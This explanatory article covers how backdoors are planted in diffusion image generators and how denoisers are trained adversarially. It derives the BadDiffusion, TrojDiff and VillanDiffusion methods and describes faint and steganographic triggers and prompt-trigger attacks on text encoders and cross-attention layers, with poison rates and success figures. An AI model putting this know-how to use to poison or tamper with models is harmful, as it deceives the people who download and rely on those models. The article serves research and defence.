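# Adversarially trained and certified denoisers in image generation, and whether they resist hidden triggers

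## How does a diffusion model make an image, and where can it be attacked?

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a neural network called the denoiser takes the partly noisy image and predicts the noise in it. Developers often publish a model's trained weights (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour), as they did for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, and many applications now use weights trained by someone else.

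An attacker can give a sound model a slightly altered input that makes its output go wrong, or tamper with the model in advance so that it produces an image of the attacker's choice whenever a secret pattern appears. Researchers met both problems earlier in image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. Against altered inputs, they developed adversarial training, which trains the network on such inputs, and certificates, which are proofs that small alterations cannot change the answer. They have since applied both to denoisers. Whether either helps against secret patterns is much less clear, because both assume that nobody has tampered with the model.

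### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which much of the work on attacks builds. Training begins by spoiling images on purpose. Take a clean image $x_0$, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and draw an array $\epsilon$ of the same size from a standard Gaussian distribution. The noisy image at step $t$ is

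$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image survives at step $t$. It is the product of $\alpha_1$ through $\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ and $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_T$ are small noise variances set by a schedule. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ steps and increased $\beta_t$ linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the weight on the image, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, is 0.72 at step 250, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1000, where almost only noise is left. The formula gives the noisy image at any step directly, so training never has to add the noise step by step.

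The denoiser, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ with $\theta$ for its weights, takes the noisy image and the step number and returns an estimate of $\epsilon$. Each round of training picks an image, a step and some noise at random, and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the squared error

$$\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right\|^2$$

Probability theory would give each step its own weight in this loss. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights because the images came out better. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, this lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a quality score on which lower is better, from 13.51 to 3.17.

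Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the procedure that calls the denoiser again and again, draws pure noise $x_T$, the seed noise, and then computes for each step from $T$ down to 1

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise, left out at the last step, and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. One common choice is $\sigma_t^2 = \beta_t$.

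For example, suppose one pixel has a clean value of 0.5 and the noise drawn for it at step 250 is 0.8. Its noisy value is then 0.724 × 0.5 + 0.690 × 0.8 = 0.914. If the denoiser estimates the noise as 0.7, this pixel would add (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 to the loss in training. In generation, with $\beta_{250}$ = 0.00506, the sampler computes (0.914 − 0.00506 / 0.690 × 0.7) / √0.99494 = 0.911, then adds fresh noise of standard deviation 0.071. A draw of $z$ = −0.5 brings the pixel to 0.875.

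The denoiser's estimate lowered the pixel by about 0.005, and the division by √0.99494 raised it by about 0.002. Generating the picture takes hundreds of these small changes, each computed from the previous result, so an error in one step can carry into later ones. Solving the noising formula for $x_0$ gives the clean value that the estimate implies, (0.914 − 0.690 × 0.7) / 0.724 = 0.595, so an error of 0.1 in the noise estimate has become an error of about 0.1 in the picture. At step 500 the same error would shift the implied pixel by 0.34, because the divisor has shrunk to 0.28. Errors at the noisiest steps shift the implied picture most, though later steps may still correct them.

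Faster samplers use the same trained denoiser. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes one, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which skips steps and adds no fresh noise. The seed noise and the prompt alone then determine the image.

### The parts of a text-to-image system

Running diffusion on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the most powerful pixel-based models of the time took 150 to 1000 days on one graphics processor. To reduce this, they added and removed the noise in a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and Stable Diffusion does the same. An image autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a picture into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels.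 A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, and cross-attention layers in the denoiser mix a weighted average of these vectors into each region of the latent. The sampler runs its loop on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end. Some models still work directly on pixels. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) experiments on two of them, DeCo and PixelGen, as well as on the latent models PixArt-α and SANA.

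| Part | Job | What an attacker can supply without touching the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Turns the prompt into vectors | The prompt |
| Image autoencoder | Compresses an uploaded picture; turns the finished latent into pixels | A picture submitted for editing |
| Denoiser | Predicts the noise at every step | Seed noise directly; prompt and picture by way of the encoders |
| Sampler | Draws the seed noise and runs the loop | Seed noise and step settings, where the software exposes them |

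Truong and colleagues collect attacks at several of these points. One adds five characters to a prompt, chosen to move the text encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original prompt. Another, PhotoGuard, alters a picture meant for editing. It searches for a change $\delta$ that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount but brings the image encoder's output close to the latent of another image, such as a plain grey one. The picture looks the same to a person, but the editing model starts from the wrong latent and returns an unrealistic image. Artists can use a tool called Glaze, which alters drawings in nearly the same way, to stop models from copying their style.

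Seed noise is harder for an attacker to control. A web service normally generates the noise itself, and the customer supplies only a text prompt and perhaps an image. But anyone who runs downloaded weights, or builds the software around them, can set the noise themselves.

### Perturbations, triggers and three kinds of attacker

The altered prompt and the altered picture are perturbations, small deliberate changes to an input that cause a wrong output from a model nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for an input on which the existing weights fail. A trigger is a pattern in the seed noise, input image or prompt that the attacker chooses first. The attacker then arranges the training so that this pattern sets off a planted behaviour, the backdoor.

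*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) uses a pair of eyeglasses, added to the seed noise of a face generator, as the trigger pattern. The generator makes faces from ordinary seed noise, but makes one particular picture of a cat when the eyeglasses are added. Both cases use the standard sampler, and only the starting point differs. A perturbation generally has to be small to escape notice, but a trigger can be large if nobody inspects the seed noise, so a search confined to small changes around ordinary inputs may never reach it.

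An attacker's options depend on when in a model's development or use they gain access. Security researchers call a set of assumptions about an attacker's access and abilities a threat model, and three threat models recur in work on diffusion models.

The most powerful attacker releases trained weights. In the scenario Chou and colleagues describe, a user downloads a model from a public repository, measures its image quality and accepts it if the score matches the advertised one. Until then, the attacker controls everything, including the training data and the loss, and can fine-tune someone else's clean model. Tampering with the text encoder alone can be enough. Truong and colleagues describe an attack in which an emoji in the prompt makes the encoder produce the vectors of a quite different prompt.

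A second attacker can only poison the training data, altering part of what an honest developer uses to train a model with the ordinary loss. In one such attack, the attacker picks a word, such as "deer", pastes a cartoon cat into pictures of other things, and labels them as deer. Attacks seem to be much less effective without control of the loss. In *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine attacks (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), this method put the planted patch into 34.1% of the images made from triggered prompts and ruined the model's ordinary output, with an FID of 105.20. An attack that also rewrote the loss reached 99.6%, with an FID of 21.34. The comparison may somewhat understate how well data poisoning works, because Lin and colleagues used richer prompts than the "a photo of a ..." template of the original experiments, which they suggest as a reason for the poor result.

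The weakest attacker can change only the model's inputs, but how much of the model they can see varies. With black-box access, they see only the finished images. Grey-box access adds the intermediate results of the denoising loop, and white-box access adds the weights. Everyone has white-box access to an openly published model, so an attacker can compute a perturbation on their own copy and use it elsewhere. An attacker limited to inputs can also set off a backdoor that someone else planted, if they know the trigger.

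### Adversarial training and certificates

Adversarial training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it for classifiers, is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each picture $x$ with label $y$, the inner part looks for the perturbation $\delta$, within an allowed set $S$, that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible; the outer part adjusts the weights to make that worst loss small. The usual method for the inner search, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the picture a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves $S$. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained in this way still labelled 46% of pictures correctly under an iterative attack with full access to the network.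 That figure is a measurement, and a better search might lower it. (A denoiser has no labels to get wrong, so its version of the loss must measure a distance instead. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* uses the same phrase for something else, namely training a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones.)

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input below a stated size, the certified radius, can alter the output beyond a stated limit. For a classifier, this means that the label stays the same. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtained such proofs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by taking the majority answer over many noisy copies of each picture. The proof applies to the classifier's weights as they are, regardless of who produced them. The classifier was right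 on 67% of unaltered test pictures. On 49%, it was right and provably stayed right for every perturbation of length below 0.5, where length is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 1000 pixels by 8 of their 255 brightness levels. At a radius of 3.0, the best certified figure was 12%.

### Scoring the images and the attacks

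Heusel and colleagues introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). The user passes a set of real and a set of generated images through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, and records the features it computes for each image. With $\mu_r, \Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of the real images' features and $\mu_g, \Sigma_g$ for those of the generated ones,

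$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The formula uses only means and covariances, so two different distributions can have a distance of zero. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives an example in which one distribution has unlimited tails and the other is confined to a box. A single number also cannot show whether a model makes poor pictures or good pictures with too little variety, as *CADMA* (2026) points out. According to *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026), training the features for recognition also makes them insensitive to texture and sharpness, which people notice at once.

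Sample size also affects FID. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) cites a constructed case in which estimates from 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. Using the same number of images for every model doesn't fix this, because the bias can differ between models, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) explains. The score also depends on which real images are used. Ho and colleagues' model scored 3.17 against the CIFAR-10 training images and 5.24 against the test images. Small FID differences between papers therefore mean little, and comparisons within one experiment are safer.

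A more basic limitation of FID is that it can miss backdoors, because users compute it on images made from ordinary seed noise, and a dormant backdoor need not affect those images. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean face generator on training data that was half poisoned, its FID improved by about 10%. The additional fine-tuning may explain the gain, but a user who chose between the two models by FID would have picked the poisoned one.

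Chou and colleagues tested whether the backdoor works by generating images from 10,000 triggered noise samples and averaging the pixel-by-pixel mean squared error between each output and the target image. This measure only makes sense if the attacker wants one fixed picture. It also penalises a copy shifted a few pixels to the left, which any viewer would recognise as the target. When a defence drives the error up, the target has gone, but the model may be producing rubbish in its place.

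Attack success rate, the share of attempts that give the attacker the intended output, covers looser aims such as turning every dog into a cat. The rate depends on how the images are judged. For an attack called EvilEdit, Lin and colleagues found a success rate of 37.1% using an image classifier and 61.1% using the language model GPT-4o. The rate also doesn't measure whether the rest of the image matches the prompt. Judged by GPT-4o, an attack on the text encoder called RickRolling succeeded 96.8% of the time, but its images kept only 5.5% of what else the prompt asked for, against 85.25% for EvilEdit. A user would be far more likely to notice something wrong with RickRolling's images, despite that attack's much higher success rate.

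## How is a hidden trigger built into a denoiser?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier by pasting a patch into some training photographs and giving them the wrong label. Because a denoiser has no labels to change, the attacker must instead arrange its training so that noise containing the patch leads, step by step, to a chosen picture. Chou and colleagues developed a way to do this for their eyeglasses-and-cat attack, BadDiffusion, and most later attacks on the denoiser adapt their method.

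### The altered noising process

In ordinary training, a photograph fades into pure noise and the denoiser learns to reverse the process. BadDiffusion adds a second process for a fraction of the training examples, known as the poison rate. In these examples the target picture $y$ fades into noise that contains the trigger $r$:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right) r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

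With the usual 1000-step schedule, the weight on the target $y$ falls from almost 1 to 0.006 while the weight on the trigger $r$ rises from almost 0 to 0.994. The process therefore ends in Gaussian noise with mean $r$ instead of zero. An attacker can start generation at that end point by adding the trigger to the seed noise.

The user's sampler is the standard one, so only the denoiser's output can steer the image back to $y$. To find the output that does so, subtract $r$ from both sides:

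$$x'_t - r = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(y-r) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

This is the ordinary noising formula with $y-r$ as the clean image. An ordinary sampling step that knew the true noise would reverse it, and since $\beta_t = 1-\alpha_t$, that step is

$$x'_{t-1} - r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x'_t - r - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon\right) + \sigma_t z$$

Moving $r$ to the right-hand side gives

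$$x'_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x'_t - (1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon\right) + \sigma_t z$$

The user's sampler computes the same thing without the term in $r$, and with the denoiser's estimate in place of $\epsilon$. The two agree if the denoiser returns

$$\epsilon + c_t\, r, \qquad c_t = \frac{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}$$

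The attacker trains the denoiser to predict $\epsilon + c_t r$ on poisoned examples and the usual target $\epsilon$ on clean ones. The coefficient $c_t$ simplifies to $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$, which is 0.35 at step 250, 0.48 at step 500 and 0.50 at step 1000.

A pixel with a target value of 0.5, a trigger value of 1 and a noise draw of 0.8 has a noisy value of 0.724 × 0.5 + 0.276 × 1 + 0.690 × 0.8 = 1.190 at step 250. The backdoored denoiser should return 0.8 + 0.345 = 1.145, and the standard sampler then moves the pixel to 1.185 before adding fresh noise. If the denoiser had returned the true noise, 0.8, the sampler would have moved the pixel to 1.187. These small differences, repeated at every step, remove the trigger from the picture and leave the target.

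In Chou and colleagues' training data, $r$ is a whole photograph with the patch pasted over part of it. During generation, the attacker adds only the patch. The denoiser presumably learns to respond to the patch alone because only the patch stays the same across training examples.

### How much poison it takes

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a published CIFAR-10 model for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), using two patches and five target pictures. They concluded that a 5% poison rate was enough in most settings, which seems optimistic given their own similarity scores. On a scale where 1 means identical to the target, the triggered images scored between 0.27 and 0.65 at 5% poison, and at least 0.92 at 10%. Longer training made up for the lower rate, as two models trained from scratch for 400 epochs at 5% scored above 0.99. However, their ordinary images were worse, with an FID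 of about 18, compared with 8.5 to 9.9 for the fine-tuned models. For 256-by-256-pixel faces, a 20% rate was enough.

The FID of ordinary images did not reveal the backdoor. It improved from 14.83 for the published model to between 8.1 and 9.9 after 50 epochs of fine-tuning with 5% poison. The experiment does not show how much of that improvement came from the extra training, because the results for the control, which was fine-tuned on clean data, are contradictory. Chou and colleagues give its FID as 28.59 but describe it as better than the published model's. Very heavy poisoning sometimes damaged the images. FID reached 55 at a 90% poison rate with a plain grey square as the trigger and one of the targets. With a stop sign as the trigger, it stayed below 9 at every rate from 5% to 90%.

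The backdoor also depended on the sampler. At a 10% poison rate, one stop-sign backdoor had a mean squared error of 0.009 from its target with the standard sampler but 0.128 with DDIM, not much better than the 0.148 of a model with no backdoor. The attack was weaker with DDIM because $c_t$, as derived above, corrects only the standard sampler's step. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (Li, Ma and Cheng, 2024) derived the matching coefficient for DDIM. For small steps it is about $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, or twice $c_t$, so BadDiffusion's denoiser supplies only about half the correction that DDIM needs. Chou and colleagues found that clipping the implied picture to the normal pixel range at every step also weakened the attack.

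### Other ways to shift the noise

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, shrink the random noise as well as shifting it. With a trigger image $\delta$ and a blending number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, their poisoned examples are

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\bigl((1-\gamma)\,\delta + \gamma\,\epsilon\bigr)$$

where $y$ is again a target picture. The denoiser still learns to predict plain $\epsilon$. Chen and colleagues put the correction for the trigger into the sampler instead, which must know $\delta$ and $\gamma$ to produce the target. The attacker therefore has to control the sampling software as well as the seed noise. Someone with that much control could often just load a different model, so the threat is narrower than BadDiffusion's.

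The method can target a whole class of images as well as a single image. On CIFAR-10, when horses were the target, a classifier recognised 84.7% of the triggered images as horses, against 90% for real test photographs of horses. When the target was handwritten eights, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, the figure was 99.6%. With the blending parameter $\gamma$ at 0.9, triggered noise is too similar to ordinary noise, and the trigger sometimes has no effect. At 0.3, too little randomness is left, and traces of the trigger show in the finished image. *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) treats TrojDiff as a deliberate case of a wider effect, in which structure in the noise gives the denoiser information about the clean image.

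Chen and colleagues also used a more informative control than BadDiffusion did. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model on clean data for the same number of steps as the backdoored models, and its FID was 4.60. The backdoored models averaged between 4.61 and 4.80, depending on the kind of backdoor. With DDIM, the control scored 4.25 and the worst average was 4.82. Small FID differences are unreliable, so a user could hardly tell these models apart by their scores.

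VillanDiffusion, a 2023 attack by the researchers behind BadDiffusion, treats noising as a continuous process. In a short time $dt$ the noisy image changes by

$$dx_t = f(x_t,t)\,dt + H(t)\,r\,dt + g(t)\,dw$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ belong to the ordinary process, which shrinks the image and adds random noise $dw$. The attacker adds the middle term, choosing $H(t)$ to total 1 over the whole process. Many kinds of diffusion model fit this equation, including some that BadDiffusion's formula does not cover. According to *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), the resulting backdoors remain stable across samplers and noise schedules.

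Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, put the three attacks into a common notation, which makes the differences easier to see:

| Attack | How the trigger enters the noisy image | What the denoiser learns to return | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Added with weight $1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ | Noise plus $c_t r$ | Standard |
| TrojDiff | Added with weight $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, with the random noise shrunk by $\gamma$ | Noise alone | Attacker's own |
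| VillanDiffusion | Added at a rate $H(t)$ that the attacker chooses | The usual target plus a multiple of $r$ that depends on $H(t)$ | Several standard ones |

### How large is a trigger?

BadDiffusion's main CIFAR-10 patches covered 14 by 14 pixels. Suppose that such a patch raises every value it covers by 1, half of the range from −1 to 1, in all three colour channels. The real triggers, a grey square and a stop sign, have different values. The patch in this example changes 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values, so its length, or Euclidean norm, is √588 ≈ 24. The seed noise for a 32-by-32 image has 3072 values with a standard deviation of 1, so its typical length is √3072 ≈ 55.

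This trigger is nearly half as long as the noise that contains it. For comparison, the largest radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported for their certified ImageNet classifier was 3.0 with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, which is 6.0 on the −1 to 1 scale. Their certificate applies to photographs rather than seed noise, but it gives a rough idea of how large a change proofs have been able to cover.

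The patch raises the typical length of the noise from 55.4 to 60.5, while the length of ordinary seed noise varies by only about 0.7 between draws, so a program could detect the change without knowing the pattern. TrojDiff's noise would also stand out, because its random part had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1 in Chen and colleagues' main experiments.

Larger triggers can be easier to plant. When Chou and colleagues varied the size of the grey square, with a hat as the target, similarity to the hat was 0.94 for an 18-by-18 square, 0.31 for 14 by 14 and 0.03 for 4 by 4. Similarity did not fall steadily as the stop sign got smaller, so the trigger's pattern matters too.

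### Triggers too faint to see

Li and colleagues design the trigger by optimisation, alternating between two steps. In the first, they keep the denoiser fixed and search for a pattern, within a size limit, that brings the generated image as close as possible to the target. In the second, they keep the pattern fixed and train the denoiser to produce the target from triggered noise and normal images from ordinary noise. The first step closely resembles the search for an adversarial perturbation, except that here the attacker can also change the model to make the pattern work better.

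On CIFAR-10, with a 5% poison rate and a trigger that changed no value by more than 0.2, the mean squared error from the target was 0.003. Ordinary images had an FID of 11.76, compared with 12.80 for a clean model. A limit of 0.1 also worked. A trigger that changed every value by the full 0.2 would have a length of 11, less than half that of the illustrative patch.

Li and colleagues also made triggers that differ from one sample to the next, drawing each from a Gaussian distribution around a learned pattern, to defeat defences that look for one fixed pattern. But as they define it, the trigger adds a second, full-strength draw of random noise to the first. This doubles the variance and raises the typical length of the noise vector from 55 to 78, so these triggers may look like noise to a person, but a simple statistical check would detect them.

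*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) searches for the trigger before tampering with the model. It looks for a pattern that already pushes the clean model's output towards the target, so the later training has less to change. The pattern may change at most 20% of the input values, each by no more than 0.15. With a hat as the target on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93% of the time at a 1% poison rate and 98% at 5%. In the same tests, VillanDiffusion with a stop sign succeeded 38% of the time at 5% and 96% at 10%. This agrees with BadDiffusion's results, where targets were only partly formed at the lower rate. UIBDiffusion, a 2025 attack that finds its faint trigger by searching against an image classifier, succeeded 16% of the time at 5% and 74% at 10%. Searching against the diffusion model itself seems to give a much more efficient trigger.

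Very faint triggers in seed noise do face a statistical limit. TooBad's rules allow a length of at most √(0.2 × 3072 × 0.15²) ≈ 3.7 for a 32-by-32 image. Adding such a trigger moves the noise by 3.7 standard deviations in one direction, and nothing the denoiser does afterwards can separate triggered from ordinary noise better than the best statistical test. If triggered noise of length $L$ gives the target with probability $p$, then by a standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ordinary noise must give it with probability at least

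$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - L\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For $p$ = 0.98 and $L$ = 3.7, this is about 5%. A model that obeyed these limits would have to show the hat to an ordinary user about once in every twenty images. That is hard to reconcile with Truong and Le's finding that TooBad's ordinary images had a better FID than those of the two rival attacks, unless the triggers they tested exceeded the stated limits. At a length of 11 or 24 the bound is far too small to matter.

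### Triggers in pictures and prompts

An attacker who cannot set the seed noise may be able to put the trigger in an uploaded picture instead. A picture is not a random draw, so the same statistical limit does not apply and a fainter trigger can work reliably. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model that fills in missing parts of photographs according to a text instruction, so that it would respond to such a trigger. A small second network computes a separate trigger for each photograph, changing no value by more than 0.04 and leaving the blank area untouched. When the trigger is present, the model produces a hat regardless of the instruction. Without the trigger, it fills in photographs almost as well as a clean model, with an FID of 1.01 compared with 1.00 for the clean model.

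The trigger can even carry the picture that the attacker wants. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Parasite*, use steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another. They convert a photograph into the strengths of its coarse and fine patterns with a discrete cosine transform, alter some of those strengths to encode a second picture, and convert the result back. The changes are almost invisible. During training, whenever a photograph contains a hidden picture $y$, the denoiser learns to return

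$$\epsilon_y = \frac{x'_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $x'_t$ is the noisy version of the altered photograph. This is the noise that would be present if the clean image were $y$, so removing it leads to the hidden picture instead of the visible photograph.

BadDiffusion's attacker fixes the target before releasing the model, but Parasite's can choose a new one each time, provided it resembles the kinds of images used in training, which included letters and Chinese characters. Parasite succeeded between 97.6% and 99.5% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a related model, Realistic Vision 4.0. Wherever Chen, Pan and colleagues reported FID on untriggered inputs, it was slightly better than the baseline.

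A prompt is easier still to supply. Three attacks with triggers in the prompt, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Awakening the Hydra*, alter different parts of the system:

- Rickrolling the Artist changes only the text encoder. Fine-tuning reduces the distance between the encoder's output for a prompt with the trigger and its output for the attacker's target prompt. The attacker then swaps the altered encoder into the system.
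- BadT2I fine-tunes the denoiser, so that its noise estimates lead to the target when the trigger is in the prompt.
- EvilEdit changes the cross-attention layers, where the denoiser takes in the prompt. It calculates new values for the matrices that process the word vectors, so that the trigger's vector has the effect of the target's. This needs neither training nor data.

The difference matters for any defence that works on the denoiser. Rickrolling the Artist leaves the denoiser clean, and it correctly generates images from the text encoder's output. Replacing the encoder with a trusted copy would remove the backdoor, while retraining only the denoiser would leave the compromised encoder in place. BadT2I and EvilEdit put the backdoor in the denoiser's own weights.

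*Backdoor Sentinel* describes another way to plant a backdoor, using the personalisation tools that teach a model a new object or style from a handful of pictures. The attacker needs very few samples.

Several backdoors can also build up in one model as different people fine-tune it and pass it on. Wang and colleagues found that these backdoors tend to interfere with one another, making the attacks less reliable and the images worse. Their method, Hydra, reduces this interference by using rare words as triggers, each close in meaning to its target, and by training on clean and poisoned examples together. It also ties each trigger to one subject, so a trigger meant to turn stop signs into speed-limit signs should do nothing in a prompt about a dog. In a test with eight simulated attackers and 500 subject-target pairs in one model, about 95% of the attacks succeeded.

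## How is a denoiser trained adversarially?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore perturbations, since a picture of a cat with slightly altered pixels still shows a cat. A denoiser should instead respond to a pattern added to its noisy input by counting it as noise, so that the sampler removes it before the picture is finished. *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this difference.

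### Why the classifier recipe fails

A classifier that gives the same answer for the original and the perturbed picture is invariant. The obvious way to carry this over to a denoiser is to penalise any difference between its two noise estimates, adding this term to the ordinary loss:

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2$$

When Briglia and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with this penalty, its images had an FID of 356.9. An ordinary model scored 7.2.

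The noising formula shows what goes wrong. Write $s_t$ for $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, the weight on the noise, and suppose that the noisy image shifts by $s_t d$:

$$x_t + s_t d = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + s_t(\epsilon + d)$$

This is the same picture with noise $\epsilon+d$ instead of $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon+d$ is the correct answer. A denoiser that still returns $\epsilon$ leaves the shift in the picture. The clean image that its estimate implies is then off by $s_t d/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is 0.95$d$ at step 250 and 3.4$d$ at step 500. If the estimate rises by $d$ instead, the two changes cancel and the implied image stays where it was. This property is called equivariance:

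$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t+s_t d,\,t)=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+d$$

Briglia and colleagues also tested invariance on data simple enough that they could check the model's output exactly. One dataset was a set of points near a plane in three dimensions, and the model trained with the invariance penalty generated points well away from the plane. Another was a set of butterfly pictures rebuilt from only 25 directions of variation, which made it easy to calculate how far a generated image was from the true distribution. The model did poorly on these pictures too, and improved only as they reduced the weight of the penalty.

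### The equivariance loss

The loss that Briglia and colleagues use instead has two terms:

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\right\|^2+\lambda_t\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+s_t d,\,t)-\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+d\bigr]\right\|^2$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss. The right-hand term is zero when the estimate moves by exactly $d$, and $\lambda_t$ sets its weight. A simpler version would compare the estimate for the shifted image with the true total noise, $\epsilon+d$. Briglia and colleagues also wanted the denoiser's two outputs to constrain each other, so that its response varies smoothly from one input to the next. They took this idea from TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a classifier's outputs for clean and perturbed images.

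No value of $d$ may exceed a limit $\rho_t$ in either direction:

$$\rho_t=\frac{s_t^{\,\omega}+\kappa u}{s_t}$$

In the experiments, $\omega$ was 2, $\kappa$ was 8/255, and $u$ was a random number between 0.5 and 2. Since the noisy image moves by $s_t d$, each of its pixels can move by up to $s_t^2+\kappa u$. With $u=1$ and the usual noise schedule, that limit is 1.03 at step 1000, 0.95 at step 500, 0.51 at step 250 and 0.03 at step 1. The limit therefore shrinks during generation, but the term $\kappa u$ keeps it from vanishing in the last steps. *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?* (Briglia, Mirza and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the perturbation as large in the "noise phase" and smaller in the "content phase", when the picture takes shape.

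These are large shifts. The illustrative trigger patch described earlier, which raised every value it covered by 1, would just fit inside the limit at step 1000. That doesn't mean training would ever try such a patch, because the search for $d$ is short. It starts from random values between $-\rho_t$ and $\rho_t$ and takes a single gradient step to increase

$$J=\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+s_t d,\,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2$$

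The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value of $d$ moves up or down by the same amount, $\rho_t/\sqrt3$. The training program then clips any value that has passed the limit.

The quantity $J$ is the total change in the output, including the change that equivariance requires. The search therefore favours shifts that change the output too much, and it may miss shifts that change it too little. Maximising the right-hand term of the loss directly would find both.

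### One training step on two pixels

In a two-pixel image at step 250, the first pixel has a clean value of 0.5, noise of 0.8 and a noisy value of 0.914, as in the earlier example, and the denoiser again estimates its noise as 0.7. The second pixel has a clean value of −0.2 and noise of −0.4, so its noisy value is −0.421, and the denoiser estimates its noise as −0.5.

1. The ordinary loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² + (−0.4 + 0.5)² = 0.02.
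2. With $u=1$, the limit $\rho_t$ is 0.74. Suppose the random start is $d$ = (0.40, −0.20).
3. Suppose the gradient of $J$ is positive for both pixels. Each value of $d$ rises by 0.74/√3, or about 0.42, giving (0.82, 0.22). Clipping reduces the first to 0.74.
4. The noisy image moves by 0.690 × $d$ = (0.511, 0.152), to (1.425, −0.269).
5. An equivariant denoiser would now return (0.7 + 0.74, −0.5 + 0.22) = (1.44, −0.28). Suppose this one returns (1.20, −0.40). The squared gap is 0.24² + 0.12² = 0.072.
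6. Briglia and colleagues set $\lambda_t$ in inverse proportion to the size of the perturbation, which makes it about 0.7 here. The full loss is 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.072 = 0.07, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower it.

Before the shift, the denoiser's estimate implied a clean value of 0.595 for the first pixel. After the shift, its estimate of 1.20 implies a clean value of 0.82, so part of the perturbation remains in the image. An estimate of 1.44 would have kept the clean value at about 0.595. An invariant denoiser would still have returned 0.7, implying a clean value of 1.30, which is brighter than white.

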